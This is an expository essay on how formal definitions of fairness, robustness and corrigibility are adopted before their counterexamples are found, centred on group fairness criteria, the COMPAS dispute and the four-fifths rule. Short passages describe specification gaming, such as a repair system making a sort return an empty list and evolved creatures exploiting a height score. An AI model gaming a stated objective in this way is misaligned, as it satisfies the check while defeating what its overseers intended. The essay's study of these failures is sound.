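# How Formal Definitions in AI Safety and Fairness Are Adopted Before Their Edge Cases Are Tested

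## What a formal definition is and how it can fail

A formal definition is a mathematical condition offered as the meaning of an ordinary word, so that anyone can check whether a system meets it. Researchers in AI safety and algorithmic fairness have written such conditions for "fair", "robust", "harm", "low impact" and "corrigible" (accepting correction and shutdown by the people responsible, without resisting or manipulating them). Others have then built on these conditions in papers, software and sometimes law.

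Demographic parity, which *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes as perhaps the simplest group fairness condition to state, requires a procedure to accept the same fraction of every group. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives an example in which 20 men and 10 women apply for a job and the firm hires 10 of the men, so parity requires it to hire exactly 5 of the women. If the firm interviewed the men carefully and hired the best ten, but chose five women at random, it would satisfy the condition exactly. Hardly anyone would call that procedure fair, since it could reject the best-qualified woman by chance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), which describes a case of this kind, adds that people hired at random will tend to do worse in the job, which gives a firm that wants to avoid hiring women a reason not to hire them next time.

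The hat is a counterexample, a specific case that fits the definition but not the intended idea, or fits the idea but not the definition. Similar cases appear to arise in practice. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) mentions firms whose auditors apparently checked that enough minority candidates got interviews, while nobody took much care to ensure that the firms invited the strongest ones.

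### When a mismatch counts as a flaw

Whether a gap between a word and its formal definition matters depends on the kind of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds. A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning, so earlier usage cannot refute it. A descriptive definition has to fit existing usage, and a lack of fit is an objection to it. What the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication falls between the two, because it keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest.

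A standard example from set theory is the definition of the ordered pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Oddly, this makes x a member of a member of the pair, which isn't part of the ordinary meaning of "pair". That is no objection to the definition, because it has the property that matters: two pairs are equal exactly when their first components match and their second components match.

Most formal definitions of "fair" or "harm" are best read as explications, so a counterexample damages them only if it defeats their purpose. The hat example does, because the definition was meant to protect applicants from discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from definitions with no possible ones. The stricter standard is important when a computer searches for ways to satisfy a condition, because the search can turn a possible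 counterexample into an actual one.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A theorem is a statement proved from definitions and axioms. The proof does not show that the definitions capture the idea behind them, which people easily forget when they see the word "proved."

Proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that a proof is logically valid, but not that the statement it proves means what its writer intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes the checker, possibly with a complete proof, but differs from the intended mathematics. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an example from security software that AI agents wrote. One routine for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest parameter set but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted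 the routine, and it passed the test cases for the smallest set. Only tests with known answers for the larger sets exposed the mistake.

Errors in a formal statement can be hard to catch by review. *AI4SLT* (2026), which formalized part of statistical learning theory in Lean, reports three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of AI review. One bounded the area under a curve by the area of a rectangle, which can fail if the curve rises above the rectangle's top. The AI agent kept leaving the proof unfinished and proposing larger rewrites until a human built explicit counterexamples showing that the statement was false.

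Sometimes the gap is in the problem as a person originally stated it. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who correctly noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Thomas Bloom, on the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), was also right to call the proof a correct solution to a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source.

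Older fields went through the same thing more slowly. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) describes how mathematicians argued over counterexamples for a century or more before they had a rigorous definition of a certain class of polyhedra. In cryptography, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) found in *Another look at security definitions* that even elegant definitions of "provable security" leave out many types of attack. A provably secure scheme may therefore still be vulnerable to real attackers whom its definition doesn't cover.

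### Four ways to fail

- The definition permits what it should forbid. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model had to specify that two numbers share no common factor and checked only that they were not both even, which lets through 3 and 6.
- It forbids what it should permit. When default rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out a lender who predicts every default correctly, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.
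- It cannot hold together with another accepted definition. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this of three fairness conditions on risk scores.
- It holds until something optimises for it. A program-repair system in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) had to make a sorting program produce output with nothing out of order, and made it return an empty list.

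People usually notice when a definition is too strict, because a good program or a good lender fails the check and somebody complains. A definition that is too weak can go unnoticed. *Verus-SpecGym* treats weak conditions on a program's output as particularly dangerous because they can let incorrect code pass formal verification. Demographic parity is both too strict and too weak. Its weakness is that it lets a lender accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one of the groups.

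Their repair (a change to a definition that removes a known counterexample) was equalized odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups. A perfect predictor always meets it. Kleinberg and colleagues soon found an incompatibility between calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group, and two conditions that generalise equal error rates. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates (the share of each group that truly has the predicted outcome). The conditions can therefore conflict even if each is unobjectionable on its own.

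The empty list is, strictly, another case of a definition that permits too much. It had always satisfied "nothing out of order", but the tests were written for human programmers, who would never have submitted one. The repair system kept whatever variants passed the most tests. A corrected definition can also permit too much. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how a researcher, Krcah, bred simulated creatures to jump and scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled over and flung their feet into the air, which raised their scores nearly tenfold without any jumping.

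This is usually called Goodhart's law: a measure that stands in for a goal stops being a good stand-in once someone optimises it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites recent mathematical results on how strong optimisation turns a gap between intent and behaviour into a significant failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the question is whether optimising the stated criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. Many omissions never have that effect, so an incomplete definition is not always dangerous.

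Some definitions do hold up. John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* gives the example of electronic equipment that leaks a radio signal. An engineer might define "no leak" as zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside, but that definition is too weak. Suppose the inside signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the radio signal is its square. The inside signal averages zero, and so does the product of the two signals, so the correlation is zero. Yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the inside signal is 0. Zero mutual information is a stronger condition because it means that receiving the radio signal leaves the odds of every inside signal unchanged, so no eavesdropper, however clever, can learn anything about the inside signals from the radio signal. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "True Name" and thinks alignment research needs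 one for concepts like corrigibility.

People disagree about whether those concepts have a right definition. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, compares the search to the theory of computation, where mathematicians found the right definition largely by thinking. A critic replying to him objects that computation may be a lucky exception, and that only experiments can show whether a formalism corresponds to anything real. The definitions people have already tried provide some evidence, but not enough to settle the dispute.

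### Degrees of adoption

A definition is adopted when people other than its authors use it. Adoption has four degrees: citation, use in later definitions, use in software or benchmarks, and use in law. Citation is weak evidence of adoption, since a paper may cite a definition to reject it, as Hardt and colleagues do with demographic parity. Building a new definition on an existing one is a stronger commitment. In 2015, Michael Feldman and colleagues built on demographic parity with a version that compares acceptance rates as a ratio, which they tied to the "80% rule" of the legal literature. In software or a benchmark, the condition is reduced to a number, and people who read the number may never see the condition. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the law requires statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, in some settings. The degrees need not come in order, since the 80%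 rule was a legal rule before anyone in machine learning wrote it as a formula.

Eight cases follow: group fairness criteria, the four-fifths rule, counterfactual fairness, robustness as a small distance between inputs, corrigibility, the off-switch game, impact measures and harm. For each, we need to establish when the definition was first stated, when it was adopted, when its first known flaw was identified and when it was repaired, if it was. The order of these dates matters as much as the gaps between them. For example, demographic parity was in the literature by 2009, and Dwork and colleagues published three counterexamples in 2011, but papers in 2013 and 2015 still aimed to achieve parity. Richard Zemel, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, led the 2013 one. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Dwork and colleagues rejected parity as a general account of fairness but granted that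 it is sometimes desirable.

### Agents, utility and causal models

Several of the eight definitions concern agents. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone whose goal is to deliver pizza. The drone also has beliefs about the world, which can be wrong. If its map labels a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

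A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to maximize expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Suppose a hot pizza counts 10, a lukewarm one 6 and a crash −20, and gusts blow on one day in ten. The short route delivers hot pizza on calm days but always ends in a crash on gusty ones. The long route delivers lukewarm pizza except on half of the gusty days, when it ends in a crash.

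| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 10% | 5% |
| Expected utility, crash = −20 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 4.7 |
| Expected utility, crash = −100 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7 |

The drone takes the short route when a crash is worth −20 and the long route when it is worth −100. The two rows describe the same world and differ only in the number someone assigned to a crash.

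The standard argument for modelling agents as utility maximisers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if it can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle or jump at a tiny change in the odds, and mixing the same third gamble into both options never reverses a ranking. Levine adds the practical argument that an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay for each trade around the circle and end up poorer. He also considers it a serious drawback that the model assumes unlimited computing power. In addition, a system that engineers train on a numerical reward often does not end up pursuing that reward. A real system may therefore be a poor fit for the idealised utility maximiser in a definition.

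A Markov decision process describes choices made in steps. It lists the possible states of the world (for a drone, its position and charge), the actions open to the agent, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier. In a partially observable version, the agent gets only a noisy reading of the state and has to estimate how likely each state is.

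A baseline is the situation that an action's results are compared with. Suppose the wind blows a garden gate open while a drone is flying. If the baseline is the world at take-off, the open gate counts as an effect of the flight. If the baseline is what would have happened had the drone stayed on the ground, the gate doesn't count, because the wind would have blown it open anyway.

A causal model describes which things cause which, with a separate mechanism for each. An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Seeing smoke makes fire more likely because the two tend to occur together, but in Levine's example, making smoke with a smoke machine need not. Statistics on smoke and fire are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

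A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person or system had one thing been different. It goes beyond an intervention because it also uses what we learn from a case that has already happened. If the drone takes the long route tomorrow, its chance of crashing is 5%. But if it took the short route today and crashed, we know that gusts were blowing, and its chance of crashing on the long route today would have been 50%. If the model instead had birds cause the long-route crashes, independently of the wind and still on one day in twenty, the crash rates on both routes would stay the same. But the chance that the drone would have crashed on the long route today would drop from 50% to 5%.

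## Group fairness criteria that cannot all hold at once

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became famous in 2016, during a dispute about a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers in educational testing had proved a very similar result in 1971, and by 1976 they had written down most of the conditions that people argued about forty years later.

### Educational testing, 1966 to 1976

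The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money. Many colleges and firms chose people by test, so they needed to know whether a test could discriminate. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces how testing researchers tried to answer that question with mathematics.

In 1966, T. Anne Cleary fitted a line to predict college grades from test scores, and defined a test as biased if the predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.7 for everyone who scores 1,000. If black students with that score average 3.0, the test is biased against them. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than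 they earned, which is bias in their favour under her definition.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test can pass Cleary's check and still produce different false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. Journalists made much the same complaint about the courts' risk score in 2016. Thorndike proposed that colleges select from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 100 applicants from one group and 40 from another would succeed, a college that admits 50 from the first must admit 20 from the second. His condition restricts only how many people are admitted from each group, so a college could satisfy it by choosing at random within each group, just as a firm can with demographic parity.

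Richard Darlington made the two definitions comparable in the same year by writing both as correlations. Let r(a, b) stand for the correlation between a and b, which is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Under Cleary's condition, someone's group adds nothing to the prediction once we know their score, so the link between group and outcome runs entirely through the score:

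r(group, score) × r(score, outcome) = r(group, outcome)

Under Thorndike's condition, the groups differ as much on the test as they do on the outcome:

r(group, score) = r(group, outcome)

If both hold, we can replace r(group, score) in Cleary's equation with r(group, outcome) and rearrange:

r(group, outcome) × (1 − r(score, outcome)) = 0

Darlington's proof reduces to a product that must equal zero, so the criteria can hold together only if group and outcome are uncorrelated or the test predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions in 2016. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the correlation version of Cleary's criterion matches the original only under extra statistical assumptions, so Darlington's proof is narrower than the later ones.

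Darlington considered two more conditions. One swaps the roles of score and outcome in Cleary's condition, so that group adds nothing to the prediction of the score once we know the outcome. The other requires no correlation between group and score, which is roughly demographic parity. The table gives the correlation between group and score that each condition requires when group and outcome have a correlation of 0.2.

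| Condition | Weak test, r(score, outcome) = 0.5 | Perfect test, r(score, outcome) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cleary with score and outcome swapped | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No correlation | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, under Cleary's condition, the worse a test predicts the outcome, the more strongly its scores must correlate with group membership. A test whose correlation with the outcome was below 0.2 could not pass, because its correlation with group membership would have to exceed 1. Thorndike's condition lies between Cleary's and the swapped version, but Darlington doubted that this would make it popular because, he wrote, psychometricians are "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by ..."

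In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a college should admit the same share of capable applicants from every group, a criterion that Hardt and colleagues called equal opportunity in 2016. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, the condition now called predictive parity, which requires that the same share of admitted applicants succeed in every group. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick combined Cole's condition with a matching one for applicants who would fail, which gives equalized odds. They rejected it, partly because they mistakenly thought it could hold only if base rates were equal. An example below shows that it can hold when base rates differ.

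The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its spring 1976 issue to the subject, after which work on definitions largely stopped, partly because the criteria conflicted and nobody had a statistical argument for preferring one to another. Linn wrote that the models contained implicit values that researchers should address explicitly. Petersen and Novick thought the criteria could legitimize the discrimination they were meant to correct, and wanted to replace them with a calculation of expected utility. Looking back in 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results disappointing and noted that the public worried more about the misuse of test scores than about anything the profession had defined.

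Testing researchers moved to a smaller problem that they could solve. They looked for individual test questions that people from one group got wrong more often than people of equal ability from another group. Test designers still do this. In 1981, with no public debate, the US Employment Service began to rank each applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991.

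### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of 22 scales that the company Northpointe built to assess criminal defendants. One of them scores the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of these scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were assessed in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk label.

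Northpointe replied in July that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of high-risk defendants of each race went on to reoffend. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked all of these claims on 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants from ProPublica's data and confirmed them. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cutoff for "high risk", a score above 4, was too low and should have been 7, but the error rates also differed considerably at 7. Both sides were therefore factually correct, but they disagreed about which of these measures mattered.

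Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) point out in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* that ProPublica's reporters had scores, races, criminal histories and outcomes for 11,575 defendants, but not the exact inputs to the COMPAS score or the method for computing it. They suggest that the dispute over COMPAS led early research to focus on fairness conditions that anyone can check using only predictions, groups and outcomes.

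All these criteria except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth. "Reoffending" in these data means a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rate for that group is too high, and a score can be calibrated to the arrests while overstating the group's true risk. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues note in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) that fairness measures based on skewed records may perpetuate the bias in them. Thorndike made the same point about test criteria in 1971.

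### Why the error rates had to differ

A confusion matrix sorts people by what a tool predicted and what they did.

| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffends | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Does not reoffend | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk, FP / (FP + TN). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labeled low-risk, FN / (FN + TP). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend, TP / (TP + FP). Predictive parity means the PPV is equal across groups. ProPublica used the two error rates, which divide by the number of people who did not reoffend and the number who did, while Northpointe used the PPV, which divides by the number labeled high-risk.

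Chouldechova connected these quantities with one formula. Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. Np of them reoffend, and the tool catches all but a fraction FNR, so TP = Np × (1 − FNR).
2. Among high-risk people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. N(1 − p) people do not reoffend, so FPR = FP / (N(1 − p)).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

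FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first factor can differ between them, and it depends solely on the base rate. For example, two groups of 1,000 could have base rates of 50% and 20%, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 300 | 120 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 |
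| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| True negatives | 300 | 720 |
| PPV | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| FNR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| FPR | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

People in Group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group, even though a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

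There are two ways to lower Group A's false positive rate to 10%. If its false negative rate stays at 40%, the tool makes 50 false positives and 300 true positives. The PPV in Group A rises to 86%, so a high-risk label means something different in each group. This case is also the counterexample to Petersen and Novick, because both error rates are equal across the groups while the base rates are not. If the PPV instead stays at 60%, the tool can make only 75 true positives with its 50 false ones, and it misses 425 of Group A's 500 reoffenders.

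In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, this difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two because black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which further raises their false positive rate.

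Whether this hurts anyone depends on how a court uses the label. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives high-risk people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Under this policy, the average penalties for innocent people in the two groups differ by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties times the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the minimum is zero and the maximum is ten months, innocent people in Group A serve three months more on average than those in Group B.

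### The same conflict for scores

A judge may see a score rather than a label, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores that stand for probabilities. Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people who get 0.3 reoffend. The scores in a group then add up to the number of people who reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

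(1 − p)x + py = p

which we can rearrange to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in two groups, where x is the average score of people without the predicted outcome and y is the average score of people with it. Calibration requires that (1 − p)x = p(1 − y) in each group, where p is the group's base rate. The analogue of equal error rates is that x and y are the same in both groups. If one group has a base rate of 50%, the equation becomes x = 1 − y, and if the other has a base rate of 20%, it becomes 4x = 1 − y. Both can be true only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the criteria no longer conflict, although a useless score that gives everyone the base rate would also satisfy them.

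Kleinberg and colleagues posted this result in September 2016. Hardt and colleagues posted their paper on equalized odds in October. They cited the result and warned that equalized odds may compromise other desirable properties of a score, so readers could find the definition and its main limitation in the same paper.

Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by adjusting a trained model's output without retraining it, using a separate cutoff for each group and randomizing where necessary. Suppose we have only the labels in the table above. One solution keeps Group A's labels and changes Group B's by relabeling a random 24% of the people labeled high risk as low risk, and a random 36% of those labeled low risk as high risk. Group B's false negative rate stays at 40%, but its false positive rate rises from 10% to 40%, so 320 innocent people are labeled high risk instead of 80. The method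 picks the solution with the lowest expected loss for the decision maker, but every solution makes Group B's labels less informative, because Group A's labels cannot be made more informative.

Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data about Group A, but I doubt the 240 extra people would see it that way.

Separate cutoffs for each race also resemble race-norming, which Congress had already banned in employment testing. Baer and colleagues call equalized odds misleading in general. They want fairness conditions that suit the case and the information a tool uses.

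### How people over-read the theorems

Each impossibility theorem applies its conditions to a single output, the score in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem and the label in Chouldechova's. The theorems therefore don't support the conclusion many readers drew, that calibration and equal error rates can never go together. A tool like COMPAS produces both a score and a label, so in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) required calibration in the scores and equal error rates only in the labels that result from applying the same cutoff to everyone.

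Suppose better data reduce Group A's false positive rate to 10% but leave its false negative rate at 40%, so that both error rates match Group B's. Each person then gets a score equal to the reoffending rate among people in their group with the same label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk: reoffenders / people | 300/350 | 120/200 |
| Score for high-risk people | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Low risk: reoffenders / people | 200/650 | 80/800 |
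| Score for low-risk people | 0.31 | 0.10 |

These scores are calibrated in both groups. A court that treats everyone above 0.5 as high risk gets these same labels, with equal error rates and one cutoff for all. The result is consistent with both Chouldechova's theorem and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because the PPV is 86% in one group and 60% in the other, and non-reoffenders' scores average 0.36 in Group A and 0.15 in Group B. The example also shows that calibration, which concerns every value of the score, is not interchangeable with predictive parity, which concerns only the label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) warns against confusing the two.

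The trick does not always work. If Group A's false positive rate stays at 40% and we make Group B's labels less accurate to match, only 27% of Group B's high-risk people reoffend, compared with 40% of Group A's low-risk people. No single cutoff can label a score of 0.27 high-risk and a score of 0.40 low-risk. Reich and Vijaykumar show that for a cutoff of 0.5, at least half of the high-risk people in each group must reoffend, and fewer than half of the low-risk people. Better data make this condition easier to meet. On the COMPAS data, their method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. The method leaves PPV unequal and usually reduces accuracy.

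In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) call the broader reading of the theorems a misconception. They recommend that a risk score be calibrated in each group and distinguish positives from negatives equally well across groups. In recidivism prediction, the second requirement can be measured by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. In their example, two groups have base rates of two thirds and one third, and a score meets both requirements perfectly even though the average scores of non-reoffenders differ between the groups.

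Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) reached a less encouraging result earlier, in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They required the score itself to meet both conditions, but relaxed equalized odds so that only one kind of error rate had to match across groups. This is sometimes possible, but the best method replaces a random share of the scores in the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. Most practitioners would object to withholding information about a patient or defendant at random, and Pleiss and colleagues advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates. Their result doesn't contradict Reich and Vijaykumar, who require equal error rates only in the final labels.

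Exact equality is also more than most people need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that nearly equalise FPR, FNR and PPV together, even with moderate differences in base rates, and confirmed this on five real datasets. Chouldechova's formula shows how this can happen. If two groups have base rates of 50% and 45%, PPVs of 62% and 58%, and FNRs of 42% and 38%, their FPRs are 36% and 37%, so none of these three measures differs by more than four points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and FNRs give FPRs of 36% and 11%.

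Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two findings are compatible because "nearly" can include sizeable differences when the tolerance is a few percentage points. Bell and colleagues also found that the conditions can be easier to meet when a programme has few places. This finding calls for some caution, since false positive rates of 1% and 4% fall within a five-point tolerance even though one is four times the other.

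### What recent work recommends

Recent advice has largely returned to Linn's 1976 position that choosing between criteria means choosing between values, and that people should make that choice openly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on what happens after the prediction. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so the book favours equal false positive rates. For a clinical score that a physician reads against one threshold, it favours calibration. In its simulation of 20,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, no shared threshold closed the gap in error rates.

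Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of group fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares the groups in one respect. If the groups' data differ at all, they can match on every listed criterion and still differ in some other respect, which a new criterion can detect. This holds even when base rates are equal. The standard of fairness here is very demanding, since it treats any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, including differences that nobody would mind. A short list can still be worth satisfying if its criteria matter to the people affected.

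Smola and Smola's result on approximate fairness is more practical. They measure the usefulness of labels as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The gap between the groups in the share of people labelled high risk, plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, must be at least the difference in base rates times the usefulness. In the example with equal error rates, both groups have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, so usefulness is 0.5. The base rates differ by 30 points, so the total must be at least 15 points. The tool labels 35% of Group A and 20% of Group B high risk, a gap of exactly 15 points. Smola and Smola compare this total to a budget that designers must decide how to spend, and think the right choice depends on the setting. Courts might put equal error rates first, while employers might care more about selecting the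 same share of each group.

Others prefer not to choose a single criterion. Zehlike and colleagues argue that decision makers are usually expected by law to balance conflicting rights, so giving one criterion absolute priority may be unlawful. Their method adjusts scores to any weighted mixture of calibration and the two balance conditions, though it cannot satisfy all three in full. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of reporting several measures, because a single one can hide the trade-off. Across eight evaluations, it reports the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds and, where possible, the 80% selection ratio and the loss of accuracy.

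The same study describes a case in which equal base rates were misleading. When Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data until the base rates matched, the usual measures suggested parity. But data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider using penalties to change the actual base rates. The impossibility theorems treat people's behaviour as fixed, but a larger fine may lead more people to comply. In Penn and Patty's model, an institution first equalises the error rates across the two groups, then sets the penalties so that both groups comply at the same rate. Predictive parity and equal error rates then hold together. Sometimes the penalties can be equal too, but in other cases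 two people with the same label must pay different fines because they belong to different groups. They do not recommend such differences, which they compare to fines that rise with income.

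## The four-fifths rule in software and law

Demographic parity almost never holds exactly, so anyone who enforces it has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. In August 1978, four US agencies set a threshold in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The agencies were the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under these Guidelines, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a firm hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is evidence of "adverse impact", which means that a practice disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended.

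The agencies hedged the four-fifths rule heavily. Under the version still in the EEOC's regulations 46 years later (EEOC, 2024), they only "generally" treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants. Even when a test has a clear adverse impact, the employer may keep it if they have validated it, usually by showing that it predicts job performance or reflects what the job involves.

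### From evidence to definition

Computer scientists wanted something more exact. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact, the usual legal name for adverse impact, if

P(yes | minority) / P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

where P(yes | minority) is the share of the minority group that gets the good outcome. They thanked three people for help with the law and took the blame for any misunderstandings.

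An exact definition let them prove something. Suppose an employer selects a share b of the minority and fails the test, so that it selects at least 1.25b of the majority. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess that every successful applicant belongs to the majority and every unsuccessful one to the minority. The guess is wrong for a share b of the minority and at most 1 − 1.25b of the majority, so the average of the two error rates is at most

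(b + 1 − 1.25b)/2 = 1/2 − b/8

When b is 40%, the limit is an error rate of 45%, slightly better than tossing a coin. If nobody can guess applicants' groups from their data with an error as low as 45%, then no procedure that uses only those data can select 40% of the minority and fail the test. An auditor can therefore clear the data without seeing the hiring algorithm. A very selective employer's data are hard to clear. At b = 4%, the limit is 49.5%, so the data must be almost useless for guessing anyone's group.

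Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how Feldman and colleagues' formula differs from the Guidelines. The formula turns what was evidence for an enforcement agency into a definition, and applies it to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, not just hiring. It also compares only two groups, and divides by the majority's rate instead of the highest rate. If an employer selects 50% of the majority and 80% of the minority, the majority's ratio under the Guidelines is 0.63, which is evidence of adverse impact. Under the formula, the ratio is 1.6, which passes. Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing each group's rate by the highest rate, as the Guidelines do, and reporting the lowest result, though they would still prefer that people not call this measure "disparate impact".

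### What a court looks at

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps of a claim:

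1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

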